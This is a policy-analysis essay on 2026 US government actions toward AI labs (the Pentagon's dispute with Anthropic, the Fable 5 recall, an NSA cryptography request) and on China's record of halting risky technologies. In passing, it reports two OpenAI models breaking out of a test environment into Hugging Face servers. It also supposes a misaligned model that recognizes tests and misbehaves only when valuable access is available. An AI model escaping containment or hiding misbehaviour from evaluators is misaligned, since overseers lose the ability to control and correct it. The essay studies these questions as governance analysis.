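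Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, gave the official justification in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here."

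The developer had told Hegseth that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and he still insisted on removing the restriction, which suggests some willingness to take risks. But demanding the right to field such weapons is different from deciding to field them. If he had cared only about speed, he could have accepted the two limits and kept a model he admired. Instead, he gave up some military capability to establish that suppliers can't set conditions.

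OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A supplier has little power to insist on limits when the customer can turn to a competitor the same day. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater".

### Two labels in two courts

Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts, with opposite results. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked one label, along with Trump's government-wide ban, as Fortune (2026) reported. She paused her order for a week to let the government appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In her final ruling on August 27, she held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government. She also found that the company had no obvious way to sabotage an operation, because it could not see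 the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it.

Challenges to the other label, which is based on a 2018 law, go to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict. On September 25, it upheld the label by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

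The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the broader boycott by contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

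The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the lost contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that intentions are irrelevant under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Under the majority's reading, a company that openly trained its model to refuse a military task for safety reasons might still count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

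Both sides also cited the unpredictability of AI in their arguments. Anthropic thought it made autonomous weapons too dangerous. At a hearing in May, two judges suggested that it justified the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a government can use a company's warnings about its own model against that company, other companies have a reason not to give such warnings.

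### Proposals in Congress

Congress could set such limits by law instead of leaving them to contracts. In 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The annual defense policy law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to form a committee on AI more advanced than today's, including AGI, and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed limits on the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear launches. The two proposals would restrict particular uses, and the 2025 law creates an advisory committee. All three would leave Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models in place.

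### The June recall

On June 2, Trump signed the executive order that set up the voluntary 30-day framework. Three days later, his administration issued a national security memorandum on AI. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, agencies must prevent companies from disabling AI systems that the armed forces depend on, or from substantially changing them without the government's approval. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

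On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic described Fable as more capable than any model it had made generally available. Over the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

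At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

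The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that officials probably relied on a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. They have often used this power to control chip sales to particular Chinese buyers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, but they had never used it on anything like this scale.

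On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after the public had been without Fable for almost three weeks.

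Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

### The government's reasons and the suspicion of politics

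The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the models. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the previous two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), using the word in a different sense from researchers.

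Anthropic thought the evidence was thin. Officials had given it no written details of the jailbreak, which they said essentially involved asking Fable to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The company found that this technique uncovered a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a comparable weakness would stop nearly all new releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and because the letter was secret, outsiders could not compare its account with the government's evidence.

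Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the order a significant escalation in the politicization of AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, was baffled that Washington would cut off close allies while loosening controls on chip sales to China. Lin's ruling in August made the suspicion more reasonable, because she found that Trump and Hegseth had retaliated against the company in February.

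But a different department issued the June order, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the order followed a warning to the White House from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so Jassy had little to gain from hurting the company. That makes a purely political explanation less likely, though some officials may have been more willing to believe the worst about Anthropic than about its competitors.

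OpenAI's experience also counts against it. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI delayed the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models and first released them only to a small group of trusted partners. Altman wrote that his company did not consider this process quite "optimal". Unlike Anthropic, which received an order after its release, OpenAI received a request beforehand. But it had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

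### The request to pause cryptography research

These interventions concerned who could use a finished model, but a later one affected research. In December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request came weeks before the report.

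*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the request arose because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It is unclear whether all the labs paused. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

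The NSA's motives are hard to judge because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness known only to the agency and a few researchers could be very useful for spying. But the NSA publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption, and issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. Upgrades make the weakness less useful to the agency, so the warning suggests it was mainly trying to protect American systems.

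VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, Washington holds models back more often than the known cases suggest. Without the models' names or the officials' reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the government was being careful or merely slow.

### What the government slowed

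| Action | Development | Use inside the lab | Military and intelligence use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January strategy | No direct effect | No direct effect | Meant to speed it up | No direct effect |
| Supply-chain label | No direct effect | No direct effect | Removed Claude from Pentagon systems | No direct effect |
| June 12 order | Not restricted | Foreign employees barred | Older models unaffected | Stopped for almost three weeks |
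| GPT-5.6 request | Not restricted | Not restricted | No known limit | Delayed |
| Cryptography request | Slower in one field, if the labs complied | Slower in the same field | NSA to work closely with the remaining team | No direct effect |

The delay mostly affected the public. The June 12 order allowed Anthropic to keep training its next model, and its American employees could still use Fable and Mythos 5 for research. The ban on foreign employees using the models may have slowed some of that work, but it had nothing to do with how the models might behave inside the lab.

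The June order also did not apply to Anthropic's older models, including Mythos Preview, which the NSA was already using. According to Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos around April, the month after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Chatham House writes that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the agency use the model in cyber operations against adversaries. Hegseth's label therefore did not stop at least one Pentagon agency from using the company's most capable hacking model.

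Of these actions, only the cryptography request aimed to slow research. It covered a single field, and the NSA still wanted a small team to be able to continue the work there. A government could use the same method to slow research on AI that improves itself. But the labs told officials about their progress in cryptography, and officials would depend on similar reports to know when automated AI research was becoming dangerous.

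Restricting foreign access to AI models might eventually speed up development elsewhere. In early June, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. If European governments responded by funding their own frontier labs, the United States would have more competitors to persuade in any later attempt to slow development.

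### Caution, security or leverage

The June order distinguished between users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable but a British safety researcher could not. If the government had mainly worried about how Fable and Mythos 5 might behave, it would have restricted their use by American researchers and agencies too. The cryptography request looks more like caution, because the labs were asked to stop producing something dangerous, but officials reportedly feared what China would do with those results too. None of the published reasons for these decisions concerned a model pursuing goals of its own.

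The government's desire for leverage best explains the February dispute. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, then tried to cut the company off from every military contractor, and his officials kept negotiating after he had declared it a danger. Leverage may have been more a result of the June order than its purpose. The government obtained promises about future models that it could not have required under its voluntary framework, and it kept the power to reimpose the controls.

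Security is the most plausible motive for the June order and the cryptography request. It explains why the government excluded foreigners, why it let American companies have Mythos 5 first, and why officials worried about theft. Security and a desire for control can overlap, since an official who fears China may want more control over American companies for that reason.

A government that restricts a model for security reasons has no reason to delay its own use. Fear of a rival may make it hurry, because the advantage will last only until the rival builds or steals something similar. This helps explain how one administration could restrict public release while hurrying military use. Restrictions on public release are therefore poor evidence that officials would hold back an AGI whose main danger was misalignment.

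### Faults that fewer people can find

A gap between state and public access can make faults harder to find, because some are so rare that only a very large number of users would notice them. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations. A thousand official testers holding 100 conversations each would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public held 100 million conversations a day, about ten people a day would encounter it, and one of them might report it.

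Under Hegseth's January strategy, the armed forces were to adopt new models within 30 days after their public release, so ordinary users would have some time to discover problems first. If agencies instead start using a model during the early access that the June order encourages, they may encounter its faults before anyone else.

The developer may also learn less from military use. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. The government version only records risk scores, and Anthropic can't see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts. If Claude behaved strangely in classified work, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the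 commercial version. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency to fix it. An intelligence agency might not be allowed to describe a similar problem.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. This should catch common mistakes, but perhaps not a misaligned model that recognized the tests. Wider use would not necessarily expose such a model either, because it might misbehave only when it had access to something valuable.

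Outside experts can look for subtler problems than ordinary users can, but the June order excluded some of the best. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the order barred foreign nationals and did not exempt allied testers. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

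There is a good case for a temporary gap, such as the head start Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview. Government testers may also know about threats that a company doesn't. But early access improves a model only if the testers tell the developer what they find. In June, the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the problem, so Anthropic had to rely on what officials told it and on a report it believed was the basis for the order.

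A developer that found a serious fault might not be able to correct it in military systems, because the June 5 memorandum requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or substantially changing those systems without approval. This reasonably protects against a supplier cutting off soldiers in the middle of an operation. But if a dangerous flaw appeared in the public version of a model, the company could withdraw that version immediately, while the armed forces could keep using theirs until an official agreed to change it.

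## Chinese state decisions on risky technology

American officials who want to speed up military AI usually cite China. Writers describe its government in two incompatible ways: as reckless, because no voters or independent courts can restrain it, and as able to stop any program at will. The slowdown in *AI 2040* would require the government to use that power for years. Its past decisions about trains, reactors, a pandemic and rockets, along with its rules for AI, provide some evidence about both descriptions.

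### High-speed rail and the Wenzhou crash

China opened its first line for trains running at 350 kilometers per hour in August 2008. By the end of 2010 it had more than 8,000 kilometers of high-speed track. In February 2011 the Communist Party removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, over corruption, and in April his successor announced a lower top speed of 300 kilometers per hour. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) attributes this largely to concern that corruption had compromised the safety of the new lines. Despite this concern, the ministry opened the Beijing–Shanghai line on June 30, the eve of the party's ninetieth anniversary.

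On July 23, lightning stopped a train near the city of Wenzhou. Faulty signalling equipment showed the track as clear, and a second train ran into the first, killing 40 people and injuring 172. Lu, Shen and Zhu report in *End of the high-speed myth?* that many signalling experts had thought such a collision impossible. Officials quickly buried some of the wreckage, which made the public angrier.

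The State Council, China's cabinet, lowered train speeds on August 10, 18 days after the crash, according to the timeline in Xin (2011), *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*. It also suspended approvals of new railway projects. Spending on railway construction fell by about 30 percent that year, though lenders' worries about the ministry's debts also contributed. In December, investigators blamed "serious design flaws" and sloppy management (Railway Gazette), and the State Council held 54 people responsible, including Liu (Beijing Review, 2011).

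The pause was short. Two days after the investigation ended, state media announced the approval of a $1.4 billion line to Xi'an's airport, according to OHS Online's *Report Blames Control System Flaws for Chinese High-Speed Rail Crash* (2012). Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometers per hour in 2017, and the national network passed 50,000 kilometers in 2025. No crash on a similar scale followed in the next decade, so the government seems to have used the pause fairly well.

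### Reactors after Fukushima

China froze approvals of new nuclear plants on March 16, 2011, five days after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. China then had 13 working reactors and more than 25 under construction, the largest building program in the world. The State Council ordered inspections of all these reactors, but most construction continued.

Approvals resumed in October 2012, after 19 months, with stricter safety requirements and only for sites on the coast. China had about 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the end of 2020, short of its target of 58, partly because new reactor designs ran late. Since 2022 it has approved about ten reactors a year. Three inland projects, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, were already preparing their sites in 2011 but remain unbuilt. Critics feared that an accident would contaminate rivers that supply drinking water to millions of people,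 and officials in a county across the Yangtze from the Jiangxi site publicly opposed that project.

The restriction on inland reactors is the best evidence that the Chinese government can be cautious. Nobody in China had been hurt when the government imposed it, and it has lasted fifteen years while the coastal program grew. But China gave up little, because the coast had room for more reactors and coal could supply the rest of the power. Coal was also more dangerous than nuclear power. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Health Effects Institute attributed about 366,000 deaths in China in 2013 to pollution from burning coal.

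### The end of the COVID-19 controls

In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new disease. Three weeks later the government locked down the city of 11 million. China kept infections very low for two years, but the more contagious Omicron variant was much harder to contain, and in spring 2022 Shanghai's 25 million residents spent about two months in lockdown.

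By late November 2022, officials were recording about 40,000 infections a day. After a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths, and protests spread to several cities. On December 7 the government dropped most of its controls.

In May 2022, Jun Cai and colleagues warned in *Nature Medicine* that an uncontrolled Omicron wave could kill about 1.55 million people in six months. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster when the zero-COVID controls ended. The government could have spent the autumn vaccinating more of them, though by December the virus was probably spreading too fast for a gradual reopening.

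Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. In *JAMA Network Open*, Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet search data to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range of 710,000 to 4.43 million. Their central estimate equals about 1,300 deaths per million people in China, compared with roughly 3,300 per million in the official US count by then. The controls therefore probably saved many lives overall, although ending them suddenly wasted some of the benefit.

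This case should trouble anyone who wants a state to be able to stop quickly, because the government ended a precaution with almost no preparation.

### Falling rocket stages

China's Long March 5B rocket carries heavy cargo such as space station modules. On its early flights, the core stage, which weighs about 20 tons, reached orbit and then fell back to Earth uncontrolled. Operators of other large rockets usually steer such stages into empty ocean or keep them from reaching orbit.

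After the first flight, in May 2020, pieces of metal apparently from the rocket landed in villages in Côte d'Ivoire. China flew the same design three more times in 2021 and 2022. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research center, estimated that the July 2022 re-entry had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 230 chance of injuring or killing someone. The usual American limit is 1 in 10,000. If all four flights carried a similar risk, the chance of at least one casualty was between 0.4 and 1.7 percent.

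No injuries from the falling core stages are known. China's foreign ministry called the risk extremely low, and China finished its space station on schedule. Flights since late 2024 have used an extra upper stage, which appears to keep the core stage from staying in orbit. Engineers knew about the danger and could have designed around it, so the earlier flights are fairly good evidence of the Chinese state's appetite for risk. Most of the people at risk lived in other countries and had no way to put pressure on Beijing.

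### Rules for chatbots and cars

The Chinese government restricted generative AI before any disaster had happened. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required AI output to be true and accurate, a standard chatbots make mistakes too often to meet. A company whose model produced forbidden content would have had three months to retrain it.

Under the final rules, which took effect that August, companies only have to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The rules drop the three-month deadline and encourage innovation. They also exempt AI that an organization develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. Several economic ministries joined the Cyberspace Administration in issuing them, which may explain the change.

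The rules slowed public release. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after officials approved it. The rules exempted internal deployment, probably because the government was mainly worried about the public reading chatbots' answers about politics.

The state treated driver-assistance software more like the railways. Carmakers were promoting the software heavily when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui on March 29, 2025, killing three students. By Xiaomi's account, the software had been steering at 116 kilometers per hour and warned the driver only seconds before the crash. On April 16, again 18 days later, the industry ministry told about 60 company representatives to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. It proposed mandatory safety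 standards in September. In December it approved the first two car models that can drive themselves in limited conditions on certain roads, so the crash changed how companies introduced the technology but didn't stop it for long.

### AI Plus and the November statement

The Chinese government wants AI used almost everywhere. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A year later, a vice minister said that AI was already largely integrated into Chinese industry, from research to maintenance, and that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026)).

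*How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* (Zhou, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Companies would disclose risks and report safety incidents, but none of the measures would make a lab stop training a model. Companies would also get transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes", in which they can test products under supervision with more room for error.

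China has been slow to pass a national AI law. The State Council put a draft on its agenda in 2023, and the planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed it up, but Caixin's *China Will Accelerate Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported that the country still had no single national AI law. The delay shows that bureaucracy can slow lawmaking in a one-party state too, though ministries can still regulate AI by issuing their own rules, as they did for chatbots.

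### What *Qiushi* published

On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

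Qing Yuan asks for safety limits that nobody may cross and room for industry to experiment, but doesn't propose slowing down. The essay suggests that countries start cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. It may express the journal's view rather than a decision by the leadership. Jacquesthibs notes that Chinese lab leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself, and that one company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

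An earlier article on *Qiushi*'s website, *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), discusses an actual failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong calls loss of control a real risk but insists that refusing AI is not the answer, and blames the incident on America's market-led approach. Chinese leaders, by contrast, responded to the Fukushima accident by halting nuclear approvals at home.

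The Chinese government has shown signs of more practical preparation. In September it published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk, according to an interview in The Paper's *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026). But this is weaker evidence than an order that hurts a Chinese company's business would be.

### The talks in Shenzhen

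Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

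The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific but described the agreement in two ways, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, then that no major military operation should start without a human. The second version would leave smaller decisions to machines. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and neither government has explained how one would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

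Even a clear agreement of this kind would barely affect the pace of deployment. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI would still count as involved in the decision, so both armed forces could adopt such systems as fast as they liked. Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead. The talks did not limit what either country may build, though they may still be useful if they create contacts for an emergency.

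### Military programs

There is much less evidence on Chinese military programs, because the armed forces publish little about accidents or abandoned projects. Some of their known decisions were very risky. In October 1966, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory to check that the missile and warhead worked together. The United States had done a similar test in 1962, but over the Pacific. China also conducted the world's last atmospheric nuclear test in 1980, long after all the other nuclear powers except France had moved their tests underground.

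China has also stopped some military activity. It ended nuclear testing in July 1996, after 45 tests, and that September signed a treaty banning them. The United States had carried out more than 1,000, so China gave up a chance to catch up in warhead design. It has kept building warheads, however, and the Pentagon estimates that its arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

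The chatbot rules cover services offered to the public, so they don't govern how quickly the armed forces may adopt AI. Restraint on civilian AI is therefore weak evidence about a Chinese military AGI project, just as the recall of Fable was weak evidence about the Pentagon.

### Rollout, failure and halt

| Case | What went wrong | Government response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | Crash kills 40 | Lower speeds after 18 days, approvals suspended | Expansion resumed within months |
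| Nuclear power | Accident in Japan | Approvals frozen after 5 days | Coastal building resumed, inland sites still unbuilt |
| COVID-19 controls | Spreading infections and protests | Most controls dropped within two weeks of the protests | Probably more than a million deaths |
| Long March 5B | Debris falls abroad | No halt | Three more flights of the same design |
| Driver assistance | Crash kills three | Limits on advertising and testing after 18 days | More automated cars approved that year |

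The pattern of fast rollout, visible failure and abrupt halt fits the railways well and driver assistance fairly well. It fits reactors only loosely, since the failure happened in Japan, and it doesn't fit rockets at all. The chatbot rules came before any accident. The table lists well-known cases and omits programs that caused harm without attracting attention.

One such failure was the collapse of the Banqiao dam in 1975, which killed at least 26,000 people. The government kept its scale secret for years, so the public did not press for an end to building large dams. At Wenzhou, passengers and residents posted news of the crash online within minutes. Publicity seems to matter a great deal, although news of the rocket debris was public too and changed little, perhaps because no Chinese citizens were at risk.

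The Chinese state had warnings before the Wenzhou train crash, before it reopened in 2022 and after its first Long March 5B flight, and it went ahead each time, which supports the view that it is reckless. Officials who punish a doctor for raising an alarm will also learn about the next danger later. The state's restraint on inland reactors and its speed once it decides to act support the view that it can restrain itself. In March 2019, China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX the day after a second fatal crash, two days before the United States did, though grounding a foreign company's aircraft is easier than halting a national project.

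There is stronger evidence that Beijing can stop a risky technology quickly than that it will do so in time. It acted fastest when a danger threatened public order or its own authority and when it had little to lose by stopping. A misaligned AGI might meet neither condition. Its first serious failure could stay hidden inside a lab or leave no chance to correct it, and a halt could mean losing a race with the United States.

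A smaller AI accident that people could see and survive might lead Beijing to act sooner. The Hugging Face incident was a mild example, and it led to articles and promises but no known halt in China. An order for a Chinese lab to stop training a valuable model would be much better evidence of restraint, though outsiders might not hear about it.
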